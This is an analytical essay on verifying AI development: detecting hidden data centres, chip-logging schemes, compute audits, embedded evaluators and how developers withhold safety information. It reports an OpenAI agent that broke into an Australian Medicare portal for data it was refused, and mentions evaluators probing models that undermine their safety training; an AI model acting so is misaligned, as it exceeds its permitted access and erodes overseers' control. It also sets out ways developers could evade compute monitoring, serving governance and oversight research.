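Satellites can photograph a site without permission from its owner or its government. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its public survey of AI data centres lists three features that together distinguish these centres from warehouses and factories: cooling units outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that the cooling is hardest to conceal at large sites, because billions of dollars' worth of chips would overheat without it.

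Smaller sites have less distinctive cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

- A 10-megawatt site, with about 10,000 H100s, needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building.
- A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket.
- A 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

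A test of automated detection found a similar limit. A classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. With a 10-megawatt limit, satellites should detect a 100-day run at California's threshold, which drew about 41 megawatts in the earlier worked example, but would probably miss a run at the EU threshold, which drew about 4.

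Epoch AI estimates that its survey covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It acknowledges missing many sites below 100 megawatts. Epoch AI finds most data centres through company announcements, news reports and existing databases, then studies them in images. The survey's coverage is therefore weak evidence of how well satellites would find a site that nobody had mentioned.

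Once Epoch AI has found a site, it can usually measure it fairly well. It estimates power from the type, size and number of cooling units, and expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it once mistook the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for another type and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. It also has less to measure at Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious cooling fans outside, though one can house tens of thousands of chips. Even with a perfect power estimate, Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using the chips.

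Infrared images show heat, which can help establish whether a finished building is operating. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for this. But heat doesn't show what the computers are doing. The Pulitzer Center reports that a data centre belonging to Antel, a telecoms company in Uruguay, creates a heat island visible from space.

Operators could also place data centres underground or underwater. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that satellites would probably not detect the heat from an underwater site unless the water was shallow and calm. Construction would be much easier to see. They consider underwater sites less likely than underground ones or buildings disguised as ordinary industry, partly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs.

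### Records and people

Building a data centre creates public records. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application may list the owner, the address and the generators' capacity. Many, but not all, local governments publish these documents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that public lists of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy. Hiring is weaker evidence, since a company that recruits 40 machine-learning engineers may be building a shopping assistant. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring researchers' employment.

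A whistleblower can reveal what the chips are for, which none of the physical signals shows. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say that their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are. If each of k people independently has a probability p of reporting the project, the chance that at least one does is

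P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each person who knows about a project had a 2% chance of exposing it (an invented figure), a project known to 130 people would have a 93% chance of exposure, and one known to two people would have a 4% chance. This calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but real employees do not, since an employer who frightens them or pays them generously can keep everyone quiet at once.

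The law can also discourage people from reporting. Because California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to declare training runs, its whistleblower rules might not protect an employee who reported only that a secret run existed.

Intelligence services can recruit sources or intercept messages without the project's consent. Baker and colleagues count this as one of six possible layers of verification, though a third party can't easily check an agency's findings. An agency may also be unwilling to show evidence that would expose a source. Intercepting network traffic from outside may reveal little, because the most distinctive traffic of a training run stays inside the data centre.

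### When a capable model appears

Governments sometimes first learn of a project from its finished model. Belfield notes that, until recently, they learned of new frontier models only when a company announced them or chose to give notice. That is too late to affect training, and a company may never disclose a model that it uses only internally.

A surprisingly good model gives investigators a good reason to ask about its developer's chips, but it doesn't prove that the developer had hidden any. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, led American lawmakers to ask how a Chinese company under export controls had trained it. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) describes a letter from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China. According to the letter, Nvidia attributed R1's performance to algorithms, software and hardware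 designed to work together on H800 chips. Efficient engineering therefore explained at least part of that performance.

### Why one signal is rarely enough

Suppose a country has 5,000 sites with enough power for a large training run, and five of them contain undeclared projects. All numbers in this example are invented. A screen based on satellite images flags 90% of undeclared projects and wrongly flags 2% of harmless sites. On average, it would flag 4.5 undeclared projects and about 100 harmless sites, so an inspector who visits a flagged site would have only about a 4% chance of finding an undeclared project.

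A second screen with the same error rates can remove most of the false positives. If its mistakes are independent of the first screen's, it keeps 90% of the 4.5 real projects and 2% of the 100 false positives, leaving about four real projects and two harmless sites.

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Each flag multiplies the odds that a site is undeclared by the likelihood ratio:

probability of a flag at an undeclared site ÷ probability of a flag at a harmless site

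Here the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.02 = 45. The odds start at 1 to 999, rise to about 1 to 22 after one flag, and reach about 2 to 1 after the second.

Now suppose the second screen flags sites with flat electricity use. Many of the 100 harmless sites might be cold-storage warehouses, which need large cooling plants and also draw power all night. If the screen flags half of the 100 harmless sites, its likelihood ratio for them is 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or only 1.8.

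| Screens | Real projects flagged | Harmless sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Both, independent | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Both, second repeats a tenth of the first's false positives | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| Both, second repeats half of them | 4 | 50 | 7% |

Satellite images and power monitoring collect data in different ways, but both partly detect that a site turns a lot of electricity into heat. This makes them less independent than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest. Chip sales would be a better second check for ruling out cold-storage warehouses, because their operators have little reason to buy 10,000 AI chips.

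The screens' misses can be correlated too. To miss fewer projects, a monitoring body might investigate any site that either screen flags. If the misses were independent, it would catch an average of 4.95 of the five projects, with about 200 false positives. But a developer careful enough to disguise its building from satellites has probably thought about its electricity use too. If both screens miss the same projects, the second adds false positives without finding any more projects.

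The acceptable number of false positives depends on how intrusive the follow-up is. Sending a hundred companies letters asking what their buildings are for would be a modest burden, but surprise searches of the same companies, nearly all of them innocent, would be much harder to defend.

### Training across many small sites

Training usually happens in one place because the chips constantly exchange updates. In distributed training, separate groups of chips each work on their own copy of the model and exchange results less often. A developer could spread a run this way over many sites, each too small to attract attention.

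In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates that a developer could exceed the EU threshold with $31 million worth of hardware that falls below every proposed monitoring threshold. Exceeding California's threshold would take $3.8 billion worth. This figure is especially uncertain, because Parshall adapted Rahman's simulator and found that a run of that size needed far less hardware if the developer allowed two years for it. Rahman thinks the extra cost deters developers for now, but that regulation could change this. He concludes that chip registries, whistleblower programmes, surprise inspections and intelligence work could together make such runs detectable again.

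Parshall estimates how many inspections this would take in the United States if the small sites were hidden behind the electricity meters of larger businesses. With k hidden sites among N possible hosts, n random visits find at least one with probability

P = 1 − (1 − k ÷ N)ⁿ

Parshall considers a run of 10²⁶ operations spread across about 130 hidden sites among 235,000 possible hosts. About 5,400 visits over two years, or 2,700 a year, would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The country's workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. Spreading a run across more sites also has a drawback for the developer, because each additional hidden site makes discovery more likely.

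Smaller runs are much harder to find this way. A run of 10²⁵ operations might need only 13 sites, which raises the number of visits needed to about 24,000 a year. If the developer can hide the small sites inside much larger businesses, the figures rise to about 6,700 a year for the larger run and 40,000 for the smaller one. These figures all assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. If inspectors found them only half the time, they would need roughly twice as many visits.

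Inspectors don't need certainty to deter a developer. By Parshall's reasoning, a rational developer hides a project only if its chance of being caught is below

gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If a developer's gain from an undeclared frontier model equals the penalty, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance has to be 90%. A monitoring body can therefore make up for weaker detection with heavier penalties, but only if the developer expects them to be imposed.

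### Rented chips and lawful clusters

Quillback, the invented company from earlier sections, once trained a model on chips that its subsidiary rented abroad from a cloud company. The cloud company owned the chips, so Quillback wasn't in any sales record. The data centre would have looked ordinary in satellite images, and it had a known owner and a plausible electricity bill. The cloud company had the best chance of noticing the project, but only if it asked who owned the subsidiary and why a small firm needed thousands of chips.

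Quillback could also divide the work among several cloud companies, so that each saw only a small order. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering reports. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that providers might notice this from the data passing between groups of chips, but says this will be difficult unless they share information. Banks can report to a common authority, but cloud companies in different countries have no equivalent for AI training.

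An undeclared run can also take place on a large, lawful cluster. The owner may have registered every chip and answered every question about the building, then used some of the chips for a run that nobody declared. The site looks the same from outside, so finding such a run requires checks inside the data centre, such as comparing its logs with its power use.

### Shrinking footprints

All the physical signals become weaker as training gets more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that takes a 100-day run at 41 megawatts today would take a 100-day run at about 7 megawatts a year from now. The power needed would drop below the 10-megawatt satellite limit after about nine months. Newer chips weaken the signals further, because some need only about half as much power for the same computation.

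Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden computing capacity is the first part of a verification system to fail as dangerous models require less compute. Tracking new chips stays effective for longer because chip factories remain few and large. Scher and Thiergart also favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. But a registry that starts now may never cover chips already sold, which will be able to train more capable models each year.

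### Privacy and surveillance

Searching for suspicious electricity use can break privacy law, as a case in Sacramento shows. For more than a decade, the city's utility searched the records of all 650,000 of its customers for signs of cannabis growing and sent police more than 33,000 tips, according to EFF, a digital rights group that represented the people who sued. A California court ruled in 2025 that the programme broke a state privacy law because nobody had any particular reason to suspect the customers. It dismissed a separate claim under the state constitution.

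Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that the utility's analysts admitted high use could come from air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house. The threshold for suspicion also kept falling, from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to about 2,800, the equivalent of the 3.8-kilowatt average load that Parshall gives.

Parshall replies that an AI search could exclude homes, since even a 16-chip site would stand out on a household meter. American law also protects businesses less strictly than homes against searches. These points answer much of the objection about electricity data, though leaked hourly records can still reveal a company's working patterns to its competitors.

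Customer checks and registries could also expose sensitive information. A cloud company's records could reveal that a rival is preparing a new model, and a list of chip locations would be useful to thieves and foreign spies. Belfield proposes giving auditors anonymised reports that show how heavily a data centre is using its chips, but not what it is computing. This protects trade secrets, but an auditor who doesn't know the customer can't notice that five rentals belong to the same company. Somebody therefore has to keep the customers' names, even if they release them only when there is a specific reason for suspicion.

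Nvidia objects to building secret access into chips, saying in August 2025 that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). This is a strong argument against a remote off switch, which an attacker might learn to use, but a weaker one against a location check, which can be public and reveal only the region a chip is in. However, Foster originally planned to require both location tracking and a way to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, so chip makers have some reason to fear that the first will lead to the second.

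Baker and colleagues, who support verification, warn that it could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They would limit verification to projects using thousands of high-end chips and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Mueller, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that such limits can last. He argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which he calls unrealistic at best.

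Mueller's objection is overstated as long as dangerous training needs thousands of specialised chips, because few organisations own that many, but it becomes stronger as the number needed falls. A search for data centres above 10 megawatts would cover 335 to 1,325 sites worldwide, according to a 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. A search for sites with 16 chips would start with about 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States alone.

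## Checking the reports of declared projects

Once a developer declares a project, the monitoring body must check whether the report is true and complete. A data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a permitted model or a forbidden one, so inspectors need evidence of what the chips computed.

### Records of a model in training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way to get that evidence, and later proposals have drawn on it. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) The scheme works as follows:

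1. At random moments, a chip's firmware, its built-in control software, copies the part of the model that the chip is holding. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a slice of the weights, which changes with every step of training.
2. The chip turns the copy into a hash, a short code that identifies the copy without revealing it. The developer stores the copy, and inspectors can later read the hash.
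3. For every model, the developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. It has to match each hash to a transcript.
4. The developer and the inspectors check together that the training in the transcript would have produced the recorded slice.
5. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They confirm the serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.

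A slice contains millions or billions of numbers, which follow almost entirely from the data and settings used up to that point. Shavit thinks it plausible, though not proven, that it would be very hard for a developer to invent a different history leading to the same numbers. Inspectors would need to test the transcript without seeing the data directly, and more cheaply than by repeating the whole training run. Repeating it would cost as much as the original and require the developer to hand over its secrets, and small hardware differences would change the result.

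Inspectors can learn much more than the compute total from a transcript that passes this test, including whether the training data contained code for cyberattacks, how much of the training was reinforcement learning, and how well the model does on agreed tests. They could therefore use the same system to enforce many different rules.

### How a small sample exposes a large run

A large run leaves records on many chips, and inspectors need to find only one. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the law sets a limit of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. A record is incriminating only if the chip made it after the model had passed the limit. Shavit therefore considers a run of twice the limit and looks for records from its second half.

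1. At full speed, one chip performs about 3.15 × 10²² operations a year. The second half of the run would keep at least 314 chips busy for a year, or 0.314% of the developer's chips.
2. Each chip makes a record about once every ten days, at random. The chance that a chip in the run made at least one in the past 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%.
3. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is q = 0.00314 × 0.95, or about 0.3%.
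4. The chance that s inspections find at least one such chip is P = 1 − (1 − q)ˢ.
5. For P to reach 90%, s has to be about 771.

Inspectors would examine 771 chips over the year, less than 1% of the total, or about 63 a month. The length of the run makes little difference to the chance of detection. If the developer did the same work in 30 days, it would need about 3,800 chips, and that month's 63 inspections would still have about a 90% chance of finding one of them.

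The number of inspections depends heavily on the limit. For the same developer, Shavit gives these figures:

| Limit (operations) | Chips needed to perform that many in a year | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 |
| 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 |

If lawmakers lowered a limit sixfold each year to keep up with more efficient training, the number of visits inspectors need to make would rise roughly sixfold each year. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could watch for runs of about 10²⁵ operations worldwide, compared with 280 at the IAEA in 2021. That estimate assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The world now has about 20 million frontier AI chips, which would take about 460 inspectors if they were as fast as Shavit assumed.

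The scheme also covers only the chips that inspectors can monitor. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Others do unrelated work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish this work from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and a clean inspection would not show how they had been used.

### Six layers of evidence

A developer could try to defeat any single check by falsifying records, tampering with equipment or mislabelling its work, so later designs combine several kinds of evidence. Baker and colleagues want to establish that a developer produced its models in the way it reported, that its test results are genuine, and that its known data centres did no other large-scale work. Their six layers would each provide some evidence of this:

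1. *Security features in the chips.* The chips log traces of their own activity, as in Shavit's scheme. This gives the most detailed view, but inspectors may not trust the chip's supplier, and owners may have to replace insecure chips.
2. *Network taps.* Devices approved by both sides copy the data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with the work the developer reported.
3. *Analog sensors.* Power meters and similar instruments help estimate how much computing a site did in total. Secure computers re-run parts of the declared work, and the declared amounts have to add up to the site's total.
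4. *Whistleblower programmes.* Employees can report a false declaration confidentially.
5. *Interviews.* Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies, which works only if the staff can't lie convincingly.
6. *National intelligence.* Agencies look for evidence through informants, hacking and intercepted communications.

Governments could start using the last three fairly quickly because they need people and legal protection rather than new technology. The chip features need the most new hardware. Engineers could add some taps and sensors to existing chips, but they would first have to design and build the devices, along with small computing clusters that both sides trust. The strongest network taps would also require redesigned equipment around the chips. Baker and colleagues expect all three technical layers to remain possible to evade until researchers make substantial progress.

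In the meantime, Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could immediately take simpler steps, such as visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Another promising method restricts what chips can do, so that inspectors don't have to work out what the chips did. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal connections but only a slow link to the outside. The link could carry text to customers but would be too slow for the groups to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology.

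Most of their other methods needed years of research in 2024, and the field is still at an early stage. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* offers a high-level design and invites readers to look for flaws in it before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory.

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but I would expect some of them to fail together.

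An employer that frightens its staff weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and a flaw in the trusted clusters could undermine both the network taps and the sensors. So a monitoring body would gain more from combining a technical method with a human one than from using two of the same kind.

### Public accounts of compute use

Shavit's scheme can show whether a particular training run broke a rule. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to account for all their computing. They aim to let a company prove that it is slowing down, by showing that it has moved chips from capability research to other uses. The proposal has four steps.

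First, the company logs every job in a database. Each entry gives the type of chip, the chip-hours, who ran the job and when. For research jobs, the entry also includes the code, the data and links to any AI agent that started the job. For customer use, it includes the model and whether the conversations are later used for training.

The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into categories. Any work that improves capabilities counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. In an invented example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, while most of the rest runs misuse filters or sits idle. After a slowdown, it uses 20% for capability research and 51% for serving customers.

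The company then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it didn't count as capability research. If 10% of the compute in that category were misclassified, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. At 2%, the chance would fall to about 45%. These figures assume that a reader would recognise a misclassified project, which might be hard from the company's own description.

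Finally, an independent auditor checks the disclosure. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides this into two tasks. The auditor has to confirm that the computing it can see follows the published shares, and that the company isn't using chips it can't see. Outside estimates may help with the second task. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much compute five leading developers use, including rented capacity. If a company declared far less than Epoch AI estimated, the auditor would have a reason to ask why, though the estimate could be wrong.

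Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even with that incentive. This figure is a projection for a proposed system, not a measurement from a real audit. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

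Even if the figure is right, how much a 6% error matters depends on what the audit is checking. I take it to mean 6% of the company's total compute. An audit that accurate could easily confirm a fall in capability research from 64% to 20%. It would be less useful for enforcing the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean discuss, since the true share could be 21% when the audit finds 15%. It could also miss an entire training run. At a company with a million chips, 6% is 60,000 chips. If each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of it, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, which is about twice California's threshold of 10²⁶. A monitoring body would therefore still need to check individual runs.

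Capability research is also hard to define. A team that builds better tests for dangerous behaviour may produce data that later makes a model more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to count too much as capability research rather than too little, and to ignore activities that use little compute. They note that the simplest rule, counting everything an AI company does, would leave no room for extra safety research. Inspectors can also limit disputes by starting with the largest computing jobs, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests.

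### Anthropic's allocation figures

Anthropic has already published some figures of this kind. In September 2026, it estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, and that research and development carried out by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

Both figures are shares of research compute, so they exclude the compute used to serve customers. They also cover a single week, in which one large training run could change the shares considerably. Anthropic decided for itself what to count as safety work. An auditor whose estimate could be off by six percentage points could not distinguish a safety share of 6% of research compute from one of zero or 12%.

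Anthropic expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together. It also plans to let outside evaluators monitor the numbers, with access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. If the evaluators can see the job logs as well as the totals, they could do much of what Dean and Larsen want an auditor to do.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

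Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

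Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Independent evaluators can instead look at this material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says they should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But unlike Anthropic, it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. A reader with only the public report would have had much less basis for questioning the company's judgement. The public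 still can't check all of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on the scope of each assessment, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

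Two of the assessors have described narrow assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine their own safety training or the company's controls. The staff will look at training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits on access. Apollo may publicly explain those limits, so readers should be able to tell what it could not examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

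OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot does not fulfil Altman's promise. He thinks it may still satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

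A team assigned to assess OpenAI's tests for deception can do so thoroughly, but it may have no way to discover an unrelated training run or a problem the company left out of the assignment. An evaluator with access like an employee's could come across either by reading internal messages or talking to staff.

### Accurate reports of unsafe runs

Suppose Quillback, the invented company from earlier sections, declares a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors match every recorded slice of the model to the transcript, and the job logs are consistent with the power meter readings. They can be fairly confident about the size of the run and the data used. But the compute report is accurate even though, halfway through training, Quillback's engineers connected the model to the company's internal network and switched off the monitoring software because it slowed them down.

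Inspectors could also verify Quillback's test results. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a sealed computing environment, where neither side can see the other's secrets, and checking that the tested model is the one the company trained or released. This would stop a company from testing one model and releasing another, but it would not make a poor test better at finding dangerous behaviour. Baker and colleagues likewise point out that inspectors can confirm a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, or scored below a certain mark, without knowing whether either limit keeps anyone safe.

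Many risks depend on how a company handles its model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites, for example, whether the company monitors every use of the model and how it responds to worrying behaviour. The paper also argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face in July, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Since the break-in happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, a correct log of OpenAI's compute could have listed the whole episode as safety testing.

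## What a refusal to share safety information shows

Inspectors and evaluators can check only what a developer lets them see. When a developer holds something back, the monitoring body has to decide how suspicious to be. Karnofsky proposes that states look into any huge project that has not volunteered information about its safety practices. But developers withhold information in several ways, and their reasons range from hiding wrongdoing to ordinary caution.

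### Six ways to withhold

An open refusal is the easiest kind to recognise. On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the unredacted text of METR's report on how much AI speeds up the company's research. A week later, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

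Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter with the same title. Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne also thought the refusal strengthened concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

The report that Byrne wanted to read is a good example of redaction. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing parts. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, although METR found some of them hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

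Readers disagree about what the redacted evidence shows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR implies that it makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it.

The redactions don't look like an attempt to hide bad news. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions, including the unwelcome one that the company's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed it or cut any part of it, but made no redactions. Both facts fit the company's explanation that it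 was protecting research secrets. They are weak support, though, because the second review was fairly light, drew only on the company's internal risk report, and may have contained fewer secrets.

A partial answer is harder to notice than a refusal. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to two or how unsure the company was.

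A developer gives a misleading answer when it chooses true facts that create a false belief. Suppose a regulator asks Quillback, the invented company from earlier sections, how good its new model is at breaking into computer networks. Quillback replies that the model failed 19 of 20 test tasks. It leaves out that its testers stopped each attempt after ten minutes, and that the model completed 12 of the tasks when they gave it a day.

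Quillback might also have nothing to share. If the regulator asks for its tests of the model's biological knowledge and the company never ran any, it can honestly reply that it has no results. This still counts as withholding if a developer of that size ought to have run the tests. The regulator also learns from the reply that nobody knows whether the model is dangerous in this respect.

### The Medicare delay

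A developer can also give a full answer too late. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved some there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed from documents tabled in parliament:

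- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. It reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.
- About 36 hours later, the agency's staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox.
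- The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days between the breach and the email, from 18 June, the date the prime minister gave. OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach for up to 55 of those days, but for at least 29 days it knew and did not tell the Australian government.

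According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it waited during the second period so that it could finish investigating and give a detailed account. That is believable, but it doesn't justify the wait, because a short warning in August would have let the agency secure its server while the investigation continued. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthony Albanese's complaint about how long disclosure took. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have alerted the government sooner. Kwon also promised that OpenAI would report incidents immediately, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*.

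The company took 55 days to notice that its own agent had broken into a government server, then another 29 to tell the victim. The first delay is more worrying for safety because it shows that the company was not watching the agent closely enough. The second shows a poor disclosure procedure, which the company can fix quickly.

Australian officials could not have found OpenAI's silence suspicious before the email arrived, because they didn't know there was anything to ask about. A monitoring body can draw conclusions from silence only when it knows that an answer is missing, and the six kinds differ greatly in whether it would know.

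| Kind | Example | What the monitoring body can see |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Anthropic's reply to Byrne | The refusal and the stated reason |
| Redaction | METR's report on Anthropic | That evidence is missing, and roughly what kind |
| Partial answer | Anthropic's public estimate, as Brinsa describes it | An answer that looks complete |
| Misleading answer | Quillback's ten-minute tests | An answer that looks complete and reassuring |
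| Late answer | OpenAI's notice to Australia | Nothing, until the notice arrives |
| No test | Quillback's missing biology results | A gap, if the company admits it |

### Why silence should be bad news

In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, separately analysed sellers who know more than their customers about what they are selling. Both concluded that a seller with nothing to hide should speak up, so customers can assume the worst about one who doesn't. Applied to AI safety, the argument assumes that every project wants to look safe, and it needs four more premises:

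1. The project knows its own safety record.
2. It can prove that record cheaply, and it can't fake a better one.
3. The audience knows that the project has this information.
4. The audience is sceptical, and thinks about which projects would choose to stay silent.

Suppose each company has a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. A regulator can't see the scores, but any company can prove its own.

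If every company stayed silent, the regulator would assume that each had the average score of 50. A company with a score of 80 would then gain by proving it, and so would every other company above 50. Once they have all disclosed, the silent companies are those between 0 and 50, with an average of 25. A company with a score of 40 then looks worse than it is, so it discloses too, as does every other company above 25. The average among the silent companies falls to 12.5, and those with higher scores now have a reason to disclose.

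Even a company with an embarrassing score of 8 publishes it, because the regulator would otherwise assume a lower one. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a company with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

If the argument worked perfectly, governments would hardly need to require safety reports, because companies would publish them to avoid suspicion. The case for a legal duty therefore depends partly on how far the argument's premises are from being true of AI developers.

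### Why a safe company might stay silent

Disclosure often has a cost. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia, an accounting scholar, added one to the model, such as the harm a firm suffers when its competitors learn from what it publishes. If disclosure costs c points on the safety scale, unravelling stops at the score x where disclosing and staying silent are equally good:

x − c = x ÷ 2

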